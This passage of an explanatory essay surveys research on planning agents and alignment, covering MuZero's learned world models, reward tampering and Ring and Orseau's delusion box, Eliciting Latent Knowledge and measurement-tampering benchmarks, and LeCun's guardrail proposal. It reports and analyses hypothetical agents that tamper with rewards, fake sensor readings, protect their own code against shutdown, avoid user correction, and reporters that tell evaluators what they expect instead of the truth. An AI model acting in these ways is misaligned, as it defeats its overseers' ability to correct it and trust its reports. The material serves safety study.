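Researchers can add a decoder to the network and train it to reconstruct the observation from the latent state. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) did this for five tasks in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*. MuZero's final performance hardly changed, and in four of the tasks it began to learn sooner. Making the latent state describe the scene therefore seems to do little harm to performance.

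Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained MuZero with a decoder on five games: 9 × 9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row), Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. In Breakout, they also varied the decoder's weight in training. At weights of 1 and 15, the reconstructed pictures were mostly wrong, and the agents scored 384 and 382. At 25 and 35, the pictures were much better, but both agents scored 359. Across all their settings, scores showed no clear trend. A high score is thus poor evidence that the latent state describes the scene correctly, as one would expect from the vase argument.

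The pictures are imperfect evidence too. Even at the weight the researchers chose, the decoder left the ball out of Breakout, yet an agent could hardly score so well without tracking it, so the latent state may still hold information that is missing from the picture. A clear picture also doesn't show that MuZero would have kept the same information without a decoder, because the decoder's errors help train the encoder.

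Even with a decoder, the model might leave out a small vase in the corner of a room, because the vase would add little to the average error over all pixels. Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) point out in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* that a decoder that minimizes this average can do well while neglecting the hardest parts of the image, and they added a penalty for the worst pixel.

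Newer systems often train the model to predict its own next latent state instead. *UniZero* (2024) does this with a transformer and handles 26 Atari games with one model. According to the paper, without such a loss the predicted latent states can drift away from the encodings of what really happens, which makes planning unstable. The loss keeps the model consistent with its encoder, but if the encoder leaves out the vase, the target the model is trained to predict leaves it out too.

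None of these experiments gives a trained MuZero a new penalty and tests whether its search can avoid the penalized outcomes. The vase example illustrates what can happen, but these experiments don't measure how often it does.

### Accurate near its own habits

MuZero's model is less accurate than the theory requires, even at predicting the reward it was trained on. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 30 agents on each of two control tasks, Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart) and Lunar Lander, and 20 agents on Breakout. They compared the discounted reward that the model predicts for a sequence of actions with the discounted reward that the sequence actually earns.

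| Task | Agents | Training steps | Search without the prior | Search with the prior, against the prior alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 30 | 100,000 | works partly | better |
| Lunar Lander | 30 | 1,000,000 | fails completely | better |
| Breakout | 20 | 500,000 | fails completely | no better |

The first comparison used the agent's own policy, which had produced the training data. Predictions one or two steps ahead were almost exact, but the error grew steadily up to the longest horizons tested, 10 steps in the control tasks and 5 in Breakout. So the models were not fully value equivalent even for the policy they were trained on.

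He and colleagues then ranked every possible action sequence of a fixed length (8 steps in Cart Pole, 4 in the other environments) by how likely the agent was to take it. The less likely a sequence was, the larger the model's error. This pattern seemed to become clearer with more training, possibly because the agent's behaviour became more predictable.

They also used the model from one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's behaviour at other stages. Each model was most accurate for behaviour from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors about the better policies the agent learned later. A planner with such a model can't easily find the better policy, because the model doesn't predict a high value for it.

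The last two columns of the table come from a test of the search. To make the result depend on the model, the researchers replaced the value function with random play inside the model. They ran the search with the policy prior and with a uniform prior, which favours no action. For comparison, they repeated both searches with the exact dynamics. In Cart Pole, the search with the uniform prior did much better with the exact dynamics than with the learned model. In both control tasks, switching to the uniform prior hurt the search more with the learned model than with the exact dynamics. This was not true in Breakout, so the search's failure there is weaker evidence against the learned model.

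He and colleagues examined why the prior helps in Cart Pole. With the prior, the search stayed closer to the actions the agent usually takes, and the model's predictions along the simulated paths were more accurate. The prior therefore keeps the search where the model is more reliable, in addition to saving time as it does in AlphaZero.

### How much the search adds

The value function has the same weakness. Hamrick and colleagues tested MuZero with breadth-first search, which tries every action down to a given depth and ignores the prior. Performance collapsed, even when they replaced the learned model with the exact simulator, which left the value function as the only learned part the search relied on. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, trying each of the five actions once and taking the one with the highest value was much worse than following the prior, probably because the value function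 is wrong about the results of actions the agent rarely takes.

Jinke He and colleagues removed the value function and found that the model was unreliable when the agent departed from its usual behavior. The value function was also unreliable there when Hamrick and colleagues tested it without the model. In KataGo, a low prior can make the search miss the reply that refutes a bad plan. In MuZero, low priors also protect the search from both kinds of error, because they steer it away from many bad plans that the model or value function would overrate.

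A search that stays so close to the prior may not add much to it. Hamrick and colleagues measured how much the search adds on eight tasks by switching it off at different stages. They scaled the scores so that an untrained policy gets 0% and the full program gets 100%.

| Search for computing the prior's targets | Search for choosing actions in training | Search at test time | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
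| one step only | no | no | 46.7% |
| full | no | no | 68.5% |
| one step only | yes | no | 66.7% |
| full | yes | no | 90.3% |
| full | yes | yes | 100% |

Most of the benefit of search comes during training. An agent trained with search but acting on its prior alone kept 90.3% of the full performance. Search at test time helped strongly only in 9 × 9 Go and Acrobot, a task in which a two-jointed pendulum must swing upright. Raising the search to 625 simulations put the median score slightly below the normal program's. Using the exact simulator as well improved the median score by only about 2 percentage points.

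How much search with the learned model helps depends on the task. Jinke He and colleagues found that search substantially improved on the policy prior throughout training in their three tasks, although they note that the value function may account for some of the improvement. In full-sized Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues let MuZero search for up to ten seconds per move, a hundred times longer than in training, and it still performed as well as a search using the exact rules. In Atari games, the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations.

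The 90.3% figure is a problem for supporters of explicit planning. People can read MuZero's search code, but in most of these tasks a network that maps observations directly to actions would perform nearly as well without the search. Reading the search therefore explains little about why the agent acts as it does.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

It is surprising that MuZero plays so well with such an inaccurate model. Guei and colleagues used their decoder to examine its search. In one Gomoku search, the tree contained a stone placed on an occupied point and moves made after Black had already won. The decoded boards for these impossible states were blurred. Yet when White completed five in a row after Black's win, the value function still rated the position as a win for Black. Values stayed accurate for about ten steps beyond the end of the game.

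Averaging explains part of this, because the search scores a move by the mean value of many states. In Go, the model's values were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so the mean was much more accurate than a single prediction far ahead. In Pong, averaging made no difference, but the errors stayed within a limited range. Guei and colleagues also argue mathematically that the search still converges on the best move if the average error shrinks to zero, a condition they take from their measurements and do not prove.

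The measurements of this cancellation come from games the agent actually played. A search that seeks high values can instead accumulate errors in the same direction, so that they don't cancel, as the robot planners did when they exploited their models. More simulations kept improving play in Go and Gomoku and made no difference in Pong. The results in Breakout and Ms. Pacman fit this concern, because performance fell once the search reached thousands of simulations. The decoded states were also less accurate in those two games.

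These findings are compatible with those of He and colleagues. Guei and colleagues kept the prior, so their searches mostly stayed in familiar states, where the errors are small enough to average out. He and colleagues removed the prior, which let them test what happens when the search leaves those states.

### When outcomes are random

MuZero's dynamics function is deterministic, so it predicts a single next state even if several are possible. A model that predicts probabilities seems an obvious improvement, but MuZero's loss can then teach it the wrong ones. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, prove that the loss is uncalibrated for such models, which means that the model with the lowest loss may be incorrect. Apart from a constant, the loss for one predicted step is

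$$\bigl(\text{error in the average value}\bigr)^2+\text{variance of the value under the model}$$

The second term penalizes a model for being uncertain, even when the world is.

Suppose a robot has a 0.3 probability of slipping on a floor, and a slip carries a penalty of 20 points. The average penalty is 6. A model with the correct probability predicts this average exactly, but its variance adds 0.3 × 0.7 × 20² = 84 to the loss. A model in which the robot never slips has no variance and is wrong by 6, so its loss is only 36. If training can adjust only the probability of a slip, it will push that probability toward zero.

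Voelcker and colleagues correct this by drawing several predictions from the model, estimating their variance and subtracting it. They also recommend training the value function separately on individual states, because MuZero's loss can produce wrong values even when the model is perfect. In simulated control tasks, the correction clearly improved MuZero-style training for a humanoid and made less difference for a dog.

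A deterministic model avoids the problem in a different way, by predicting one latent state whose value equals the correct average. Voelcker and colleagues prove that it can always do this under certain continuity conditions. For the slippery floor, that state has a penalty of 6. The planner would weigh the risk correctly under the old reward. But if a rule against falling were added, the planner would have to apply it to a state in which the robot has neither fallen nor stayed upright.

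Training a deterministic model to also predict the next latent state pushes it toward the average of the two encodings. The value of that average is guaranteed to be right only if value is a constant plus a linear function of the latent state. A designer may therefore have to give up some accuracy in the values to get a more descriptive model.

### Giving a trained MuZero a new reward

Even if the latent state represents the vase and an engineer replaces the learned reward with code that includes the new penalty, the value function still reflects the old reward. It omits the penalty for any vase that would break beyond the search depth, and the policy prior still gives the old route a high probability.

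This second effect can be strong because the search gives an untried action with a low prior only a small bonus, as in KataGo. If the first step of a detour has a prior of 0.001, its bonus after the 50 simulations of an Atari search is about 0.009 on a value scale from 0 to 1, so the search will hardly ever try the detour. The engineer could remove the prior, but the search would then rely on predictions for actions the agent rarely took, where the model and the value function are least accurate.

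The closest experiment on changed rewards comes from Anand and colleagues, who added reconstruction and two other losses to MuZero to make its latent state more informative. On new levels of 16 video games, where the reward stayed largely the same, MuZero beat earlier methods and the added losses improved it further. They also trained agents on 45 simulated robot-arm tasks and tested how well the agents adapted to tasks with new reward functions. The added losses helped less in that test. This fits the view that a better description of the world is not enough when the other learned parts still reflect the old goals, although the experiment doesn't isolate that cause.

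MuZero's hand-coded search is thus constrained by a learned policy, and its model can't be cleanly separated from the objective that trained it. The policy makes the program safer in one respect, because it limits how far the search can exploit errors, but it also makes the program harder to redirect.

Supporters can fairly answer that this fault comes from MuZero's training, not from planning in general. The goal-image planners learned their models without any reward, and adding reconstruction to MuZero barely reduced its performance. Because MuZero's parts are separate, researchers could also diagnose the fault by swapping in an exact simulator or switching off the prior and seeing what changed. But to repair it, an engineer would have to do more than edit the line of code that states the goal. They would have to train the model on more than rewards and values, then retrain the value function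 and the prior for each new objective.

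## Writing a goal in terms of what the model predicts

A designer can avoid MuZero's dependence on its old reward by training the world model without any reward and writing the objective as code. Such a planner also has less incentive to seize the reward signal instead of doing the task, which alignment researchers have long worried about. But the code applies to learned predictions, so the designer has to find how the model represents the things people care about, such as a diamond or a vase.

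### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) asked what an ideal agent would do if it had a "delusion box", meaning any mechanism that let it alter its observations before receiving them.

An agent that maximizes reward receives the reward as part of its observations, so it can set the box to show the maximum reward, 1, at every step. Let *p* be the probability the agent assigns to the existence of such a box, and r̄ the average reward it expects if there is a box and it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth more than *p*. Leaving it alone is worth less than *p*r̄ + (1 − *p*), even if honest work would earn the full reward whenever no box exists. The agent therefore starts using the box, at the latest, when

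$$p>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

With r̄ = 0.5, this happens once the agent is two-thirds sure that the box exists.

An agent that feeds itself perfect reward could still be dangerous. Ring and Orseau also considered an environment that can overwrite the agent's program. Once the box supplies perfect reward, only the loss of that program can reduce the reward. Under their conditions, the ideal reward maximizer then acts exactly like an agent whose only aim is to preserve its own code, and any attempt to switch it off would conflict with that aim.

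Writing the goal in code does not by itself remove the problem. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent has a fixed test for success, but the test applies to its observations. Each step of delay halves the value of passing. Suppose honest work passes the test in 10 steps and fake observations pass it in 3. The agent then uses the box if *p* exceeds 2³⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 128. Of the four agents they studied, only the one whose sole task is to seek knowledge of its environment avoids constant use of the box.

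### Judging the future by the present objective

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, separate two kinds of tampering. An agent can change the reward function, or it can give an unchanged function false inputs. A planner with a separate objective can avoid the incentive for the first kind. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the method in 2007 for programs that can rewrite their own code, and Daniel Dewey discussed it in 2011. At time *k*, the planner scores every predicted state with the reward function it has at time *k*, whatever function it may have later:

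$$\text{reward maximizer: }\sum_{t>k}R(s_t;\theta_t)\qquad\qquad\text{present objective: }\sum_{t>k}R(s_t;\theta_k)$$

Here *s* is a state and θ is the settings of the reward function *R*. Suppose a robot's settings give 1 point for each diamond in a goal area and −1 for each rock. The robot can reach a switch that changes a rock's value to +1. It compares two plans.

| Plan | In the goal area at the end | Reward signal the robot would then receive | Score under the present settings |
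|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver the diamond | 1 diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Flip the switch, then deliver everything | 1 diamond, 2 rocks | 3 | −1 |

A reward maximizer flips the switch, but the planner with a present objective delivers the diamond, even if its world model correctly predicts that flipping the switch would triple its reward signal, because that signal isn't part of the score.

People also need to be able to correct a wrong objective. In a grid world that Everitt and colleagues use, the settings reward rocks by mistake, and the user resets them to reward diamonds when the robot passes by. A reward maximizer changes the settings to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both. A present-objective planner's behaviour depends on whether its search accounts for future changes to its settings. If it predicts that it will collect diamonds after a correction, it avoids the user, because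 its present settings don't reward diamonds. If it instead plans as though it will follow its present settings to the end, it has no reason to avoid the user or change the settings, so it accepts the correction and gathers diamonds.

The CEM planners from the robot experiments are of this last kind, since they optimize a whole action sequence as if nothing will change their objective along the way. Everitt and colleagues point out that such a planner also does nothing to protect its objective from accidents.

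The argument rests on several assumptions. The reward function must affect the world only through the planner's actions. This fails if other people or programs can read the function, because the planner might gain by changing the function to convince them that it will cooperate. The function must also score states of the world and not its own future settings. If the planner anticipates corrections, the settings must also reveal nothing about how the world works. Otherwise the planner might change them to learn something from the user's reaction.

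Above all, the system must maximize the function that people wrote. Everitt and colleagues assume that no learned component has acquired a goal of its own. This assumption excludes some of the planners described earlier. MuZero and TD-MPC2 score plans with a network trained to predict the reward signal. If tampering raised that signal during training, the network would learn to predict high reward for tampering, and the search would favor plans that include it. Even if a planner's code scored every step up to the horizon, a value function trained on the same signal would bring back the incentive to tamper beyond it.

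Often nobody can write the objective down, so the system has to learn it from people. Everitt and colleagues analyse a planner that treats the intended objective as an unknown fact and human feedback as evidence about it. The planner gains nothing by faking evidence but does gain by collecting more, and they warn that it might forcefully interrogate the user. Its designer also has to specify how feedback relates to what people want. If that specification is wrong, the planner may ignore a valid correction.

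### Fooling the camera

None of this prevents the second kind of tampering. In another of Everitt and colleagues' grid worlds, the robot's camera covers only four cells, and the objective counts the diamonds that the camera shows in the goal area. The robot can stick small pictures of diamonds on its lens by visiting certain cells. The plan with the highest score is to cover the whole view with pictures and walk to the goal area. The objective stays the same, so scoring the future by the present objective doesn't help. A goal image wouldn't help either, because a good fake would match it too.

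Bill Hibbard's remedy, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), is to define the objective on the environment state that the agent's learned model infers, instead of on the agent's observations. In the grid world, trying to add a fifth picture removes them all, so a model has to keep track of the real diamonds behind the pictures to predict what the camera will show next. An objective that counts the real diamonds gives the robot no reason to cover its lens.

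The remedy makes the goal depend on the model in two ways. First, the model has to be accurate. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and tries to dry their hair with it. Hibbard argues that an agent with a model that bad will fail in much simpler ways than by seizing its reward.

The other problem is interpreting the model's beliefs. Suppose a model is 90% confident that the diamond is in the vault. As Everitt and colleagues explain, one model may represent this belief as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). An objective written for the first model would reward the opposite outcome if engineers swapped in the second. Retraining a world model can therefore change the goal even if the code that states it stays the same. Everitt and colleagues show that a planner can lack any incentive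 to alter its own model, which keeps the relation between beliefs and the world stable, but someone still has to work out what that relation is.

### The SmartVault

The best-known account of this difficulty is a thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center. An AI system guards a diamond in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery. A learned predictor takes recent camera images and a possible action sequence, and forecasts what the camera will show. People judge the forecast videos, and a search looks for action sequences whose videos they would approve of. Many action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so they can judge only the video.

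Some plans that score well keep the diamond safe, but others swap it for a fake or put a picture in front of the lens. The adversarial plans in the robot experiments failed because the world model was wrong. With these tampering plans, the forecast may be perfectly accurate, because the camera will show a diamond, so more accurate forecasts would not solve the problem. More cameras would make tampering harder, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to depend on people adding sensors faster than the system finds ways around them.

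"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" proposes adding a second output to the network, called the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether a diamond is still on its pedestal. If a thief takes the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the camera, the predictor must somehow represent the picture to forecast correctly that the camera will still show a diamond. The paper calls this latent knowledge, meaning information that affects the forecast but isn't visible in it. A planner could use the reporter to reject any plan that would leave the diamond missing from its pedestal.

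Engineers have to train the reporter on situations where people know the right answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well in those situations. The "direct translator" finds the parts of the predictor's computation that represent the diamond and puts them into words. The "human simulator" uses only the actions and the forecast video to predict what a person who saw them would believe.

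| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | In the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | the diamond | safe | safe | yes |
| A thief takes it | an empty pedestal | gone | gone | yes |
| A thief takes it and clumsily blocks the lens | obvious tampering | gone | gone | yes |
| A thief takes it and fakes the image perfectly | the diamond | gone | safe | no |

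The two differ only in the last row, which is the case the reporter is meant to handle. People can't label such cases because they can't recognise them. If people mislabel some of the training data, the human simulator fits it better because it reproduces their mistakes.

### Attempts to favour the honest reporter

Christiano and colleagues look for a training method through a kind of game in which one side proposes a method and the other describes a possible world where that method produces a dishonest reporter. They usually assume that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which arrows show which variables depend on which others.

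The simplest idea is to collect harder examples. A person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the result truthfully. A reporter that simulates an ordinary observer would get these examples wrong. But a reporter that simulates a human who checks for every trick any human could think of would get them right, and it would still miss an attack that exploits physics no human understands. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but that might take far more computation than training the SmartVault did.

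The predictor may also have no variable for a diamond, a limit that no amount of teaching removes. It might represent what is at each point in space, in which case a translator could find the diamond by checking each point. Or it might use concepts with no short description in human terms. Christiano and colleagues call the search for the right correspondence between the model's concepts and ours "ontology identification", where an ontology is the set of things a model uses to describe the world.

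Other proposals penalize the human simulator for how it works. Each has a counterexample.

- **Simplicity.** The translator only has to encode how each human concept appears in the predictor, while the simulator has to encode a whole human way of reasoning. But a larger predictor may need a longer translation, for example from fields to atoms to molecules to solid objects, and the human stays the same size.
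- **Speed.** The translator can reuse reasoning that the predictor has already done. This fails if the questions in training are easy enough for the simulator to answer cheaply. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that a clever choice of questions would make it work.
- **Early answers.** The predictor works out the theft before it works out the final video, so training could penalize reporters that use late stages of the computation. But a thief might tamper with the camera first and take the diamond only if nobody could notice. The reporter could then conclude that people will believe the diamond is safe before the predictor has settled whether the thief takes it.

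Because the report's goal is a method that works in the worst case, these counterexamples only need to be conceivable. A single one is enough to reject a proposal, however unlikely that failure is in a real network.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved a formal version of the central worry. They call an answer honest if it is the most probable one according to the system's own model of the world. An "evaluation simulator" instead gives the answer its grader would consider most probable. Their example is a system trained on an engineer's labels to judge whether computer code is correct.

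Suppose the engineer labels 1,000 programs and misjudges 20 of them in a consistent way. An honest system that is always right agrees with 980 labels, while an evaluation simulator agrees with all 1,000. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every system that is fully capable at the training objective is the evaluation simulator. If the engineer makes no mistakes, both systems agree with all 1,000 labels. Friedl and colleagues prove that training may still produce the simulator in this case if the evaluator would make mistakes somewhere outside the training data and the training method does not favor one equally capable system over another.

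They derive this from a general result about goal misgeneralization. Telling the truth and matching the evaluator earn the same points on every training question, as the two goals in CoinRun do. A planner whose written objective uses a trained reporter therefore still has the problem that writing the objective was supposed to avoid, but in a smaller part that engineers can test separately.

The theorem shows only that the bad outcome is possible. Real training methods favor some networks over others, and researchers can use information from inside the network as well as its answers. But the theorem also understates the difficulty in one way, because it assumes that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables, which leaves out ontology identification.

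### Experiments with tampered measurements

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built four text datasets to study how often training finds the wrong reporter. Each example comes with several measurements of whether some outcome occurred. In a small trusted part of the data, the measurements always match the truth. In the rest, the measurements are sometimes all positive even though the outcome did not occur. These cases are called fake positives.

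The first dataset is a small version of SmartVault. Each example is a short Python program in which a vault starts with a diamond inside, and then a protector and a robber act on the vault. The program measures the greatest shine and hardness in the vault and prints its contents. In one fake positive, the robber swaps the diamond for an equally hard rock, and the protector has overwritten the code that measures shine and prints the contents.

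| Dataset | Question | Measurements | Training examples | Trusted | Fake positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Is the diamond still in the vault? | shine, hardness, printed contents | 25,000 in each of 8 versions | 20% | 8% |
| Stories | Will the AI in the story make its profit target? | three checks by an auditor, as predicted by GPT-4 | 3,825 | 11% | 13% |
| Text properties | Does a text meet a certain condition? | three features of an edited version | 5,313 | 25% | 2% |
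| Program correctness | Is this function correct? | results of 5 to 10 tests | 113,560 | 10% | 4.5% |

The researchers trained a language model to predict the measurements, so it corresponds to the SmartVault's predictor. They then tried to turn it into a detector that scores real successes above fake ones, without using true labels from the untrusted data. Several of their methods use a probe, a small classifier that takes the network's internal activity as input.

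One method relies on incomplete tampering, as when a robber fakes the hardness but forgets the shine, so the measurements disagree. A probe learns to recognise these cases, and the researchers then apply it to cases where all the measurements agree. This method did best on the stories, though it was far from perfect, and it also beat simple methods on the text properties. On the diamond data, four methods beat the simple ones, but the paper's accounts of how close they came to a probe trained on true labels conflict. On program correctness, no method improved on the simplest ones.

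The stories are a clear example of latent knowledge that is hard to extract. A probe trained on true labels separated real from fake successes almost perfectly, so the information was in the network. A probe trained only on trusted examples, which were easy cases with correct labels, did worse than chance on the hard cases, scoring fake successes higher than real ones more often than not.

These datasets are artificial, and Roger and colleagues suspect that two of them are unrealistically hard because failed tampering leaves no strong evidence. More seriously, nobody searched for examples that would fool the detectors. A planner that used such a detector to accept or reject plans would automatically search for them, as the robot planners did with their world models, so success on a fixed dataset is weak evidence of how well a detector would work during planning.

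In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tried to work around an evaluator's flaw by telling the model about it. They trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was right. Correctly rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point, and wrongly agreeing with it earned *s* points, where *s* varied between 0.5 and 1.5. A label in each prompt described how suggestible the evaluator was. After training, the researchers gave the model a label it had never seen, which described an evaluator who was not suggestible at all.

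The model then agreed with an average of 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% after the same training without labels and 47.6% with labels in random order. The method worked in six of nine training runs and failed in three. This is modest evidence that a network can generalize from fallible evaluators to a better one. But anyone can check the sums used here, and the training reward depended on whether the user was right. Nobody can supply such a reward in the SmartVault's hard cases.

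### Side effects nobody listed

The SmartVault's owner at least knows that the diamond matters. In *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022) consider goals that leave out something people care about. They write about symbolic planners, which describe a situation as a list of facts that are true or false, such as whether a door is open. People have usually written the facts, the effects of actions and the goal together, so the goal tended to mention everything relevant in the model. If a program learns the model from data, the person who states the goal may never have studied that model.

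Klassen and colleagues define a side effect as any change that a plan causes in the real world and that the goal did not explicitly ask for. They list six ways in which a goal can fail to rule out a harmful one:

1. The person doesn't think of the effect. Someone who tells a robot to cross a room may not consider the vase in its path.
2. The person misunderstands a learned term, for instance how little an object must be to count as "small" in the model.
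3. The person doesn't know all the model's terms and so omits a condition that the model could have expressed.
4. The model has no term for the effect, so nobody can directly exclude it. A MuZero-style model that merges the rooms with the whole and the broken vase has this fault.
5. The model wrongly predicts that the effect is impossible, and the person relies on that.
6. The person expects the planner to fill the gaps with common sense, as a human assistant would.

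Writing a model by hand makes the first three problems less likely, because its author has to choose the terms and think about the part of the world they describe. Better documentation of the model could help with the second and third, but the fourth requires a new representation. With the fifth, even a complete goal may fail, because the planner will choose a plan that appears to satisfy it but doesn't.

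Klassen and colleagues also see an advantage in learned models. A general-purpose model may have a very large vocabulary, with terms for many effects that the person never thought of, and a planner can use those terms without being told which ones matter. In their example, a truck has to reach a factory and leaks oil as it drives, which blocks the paths of a beaver and a raccoon. The goal mentions only the factory, but the model records whether each patch of ground is contaminated with oil and predicts that animals can't cross the oil.

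In earlier work, Klassen and others tried several written objectives for such problems. One minimizes the number of facts the plan changes. Another takes a list of goals the other agents might have and minimizes the number that become unreachable for them. Under the second objective, the truck does better by cleaning up a few patches of oil so that the animals can pass, even if the person who sent it to the factory never thought about oil.

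Counting changed facts avoids part of the SmartVault's difficulty, since the planner can count changes without anyone knowing what each fact means. But an opened door counts the same as a poisoned pond, so this method discourages useful changes along with harmful ones. Counting blocked goals separates useful changes from harmful ones better, but somebody has to supply the goals, and the planner has to find the beaver in its model. In other methods, people say which features a plan may change, or choose from several plans. A person who picks the plan can sometimes avoid an effect that the model cannot represent, but this takes more human work.

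The evidence for this advantage is thin so far. Klassen and colleagues wrote a position paper, and the truck problem's model was built by hand, with the facts about oil included on purpose. A model learned from images represents such facts only if its training teaches it to, which is why Klassen and colleagues want researchers to train models on more effects than any single goal requires. The robot planners' world models learn without a goal, so they may record many such effects. But their latent states do not consist of separate facts, so penalizing changes in those states means penalizing a learned distance, which can be as poor a guide to harm as it was to progress toward a goal image.

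## LeCun's proposal for AI driven by fixed costs and guardrails

People who give a planner a goal often forget to mention things they care about, such as a vase in the robot's path. Yann LeCun proposes building in safety rules that apply to every task, whether or not the person setting the task thinks of them. Training never changes these rules, and the planner takes them into account whenever it compares plans. LeCun intends the design as a route to human-level intelligence, so it is far more ambitious than planners that push blocks in a simulator.

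### The parts of the architecture

LeCun's position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) sets out the design. The design's perception module, world model and actor correspond to the encoder, world model and planner of the goal-image systems, and like those systems it replans after every few actions.

LeCun's main addition is a more elaborate cost. The intrinsic cost measures what he calls the agent's "discomfort" in a given state. It might be high when the battery is low or a person nearby is in pain, and low when the robot is standing up or people nearby are happy. Designers build these terms in, and LeCun insists that nothing should alter them afterwards. The critic is a value function, a network trained to predict the intrinsic costs that will come later. The total cost of a state *s* is

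$$C(s)=\sum_i u_i\,IC_i(s)+\sum_j v_j\,TC_j(s)$$

Each *IC* is a fixed term of the intrinsic cost, each *TC* is a trained term of the critic, and *u* and *v* are weights. The planner adds up this cost over the states it predicts.

The critic learns from a memory that stores each state with its time and its intrinsic cost. To train the critic, the system retrieves a past state and the intrinsic cost recorded some time later, then adjusts the critic to predict that cost from the state. If a robot steps onto a steep ramp and falls ten seconds later, at a cost of 50, the critic learns to predict a high cost for the ramp. The planner can then avoid the ramp even if it doesn't search far enough ahead to reach the fall.

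Another module, the configurator, prepares the other parts for each task. It sets the weights *u* and *v* and divides the task into subgoals. LeCun calls it "the most mysterious" part of the proposal and leaves open how it would learn to find the subgoals.

Because planning is slow, the system can also train a policy to imitate the planner's choices. It can then act on that policy alone, without using the world model or the cost to choose actions.

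Much of the design is therefore learned. LeCun writes that it differs from classical control in that its world model and cost function are learned. Since the intrinsic cost is fixed, the learned part of the cost must be the critic.

### The safety claim

In *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for his Harvard talk, LeCun (2024) calls the safety rules guardrail objectives. They are "immutable objective terms" that the planner minimizes together with the task cost, and LeCun says they can make systems "safe by construction."

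LeCun repeated the claim in a lecture at Brown University in April 2026. His slides, *World Models* (2026), describe a system that searches for actions "subject to safety guardrails." AMI Labs, the company he chairs, uses the same phrase on its website and lists "controllable and safe" among the four properties of the systems it is building. The company has raised over $1 billion, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). In the lecture, LeCun said that almost no current AI agents can predict the outcome of their actions, and that acting without such predictions "might be dangerous."

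In the 2024 slides, the guardrail costs apply to every predicted state in a plan. This improves on the usual goal-image planner, which scores only the final state. If a robot knocks someone over on its way to the right place, the final state may look perfect, but a guardrail cost would count the collision.

Long tasks make such checks harder. LeCun wants to plan them at several levels, each with its own guardrails. In his example of a trip from a New York office to Paris, the top-level plan is to get to the airport and take a flight, while lower-level plans cover leaving the building and finding a taxi. Higher levels can predict further ahead because their predictions leave out details. A guardrail against bumping into pedestrians needs those details, so it can work only at a low level, where predictions cover a short time. Guardrails at both levels could miss a slow harm to something small.

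In the Brown slides, LeCun also advises researchers to abandon reinforcement learning in favour of model predictive control. He would use reinforcement learning only when a plan does not lead to the predicted outcome, to adjust the world model or the critic. This would make the failure in CoinRun, where trial and error produced a policy with the wrong goal, less likely. Comparing predictions with results is also a sensible way to find errors in the world model, but it can't reveal a bad objective. If the robot predicts that it will break the vase and then breaks it, the outcome matches the prediction and nothing prompts a correction.

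### Penalties and hard limits

In the 2022 equation, a guardrail is one term in a sum, so a large enough benefit elsewhere can outweigh it. Suppose a hospital robot can take a crowded corridor in 20 seconds or a detour in 60, and each second adds 1 point to the total cost. A guardrail adds 30 points for passing too close to a patient. The corridor then totals 50 points and the detour 60, so the robot takes the corridor. Raising the guardrail to 50 points brings the corridor to 70, and the robot takes the detour. If building work then lengthens the detour to 80 seconds, the robot goes back to the corridor.

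Supporters can answer that a guardrail should be a hard limit that no benefit can outweigh. The 2026 wording suggests this, since "subject to" is the usual mathematical phrase for a condition that every solution must meet. The slides also use the term "safety constraints," although their diagrams still show guardrail costs. A hard limit would rule out the corridor no matter how long the detour was. The designer would then have to decide what the robot does when every available plan breaks the limit.

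Even a hard limit applies only to the outcomes the world model predicts. Suppose the planner compares 10,000 plans, of which 9,900 would bring the robot too close to a patient, and the world model wrongly predicts that 1% of these are safe. Then 99 bad plans pass the check along with the 100 good ones. If going close to patients saves time, a planner that picks the fastest plan will probably choose a bad one, even though the check rejected 99% of them.

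LeCun acknowledges in his 2024 slides that the problems still to solve include planning with inaccurate world models and preventing bad plans where the model is uncertain. Guardrails can make a system safe by construction only if these two problems are solved.

### What a fixed cost secures

LeCun fixes the intrinsic cost to prevent "uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors," and this does offer some protection. Training can't remove the term for people's pain from a robot's intrinsic cost, even if the robot often benefits from ignoring that pain. Engineers can also check the critic against the fixed cost. If the critic predicted a cost of 5 and the intrinsic cost later came to 50, the critic was wrong.

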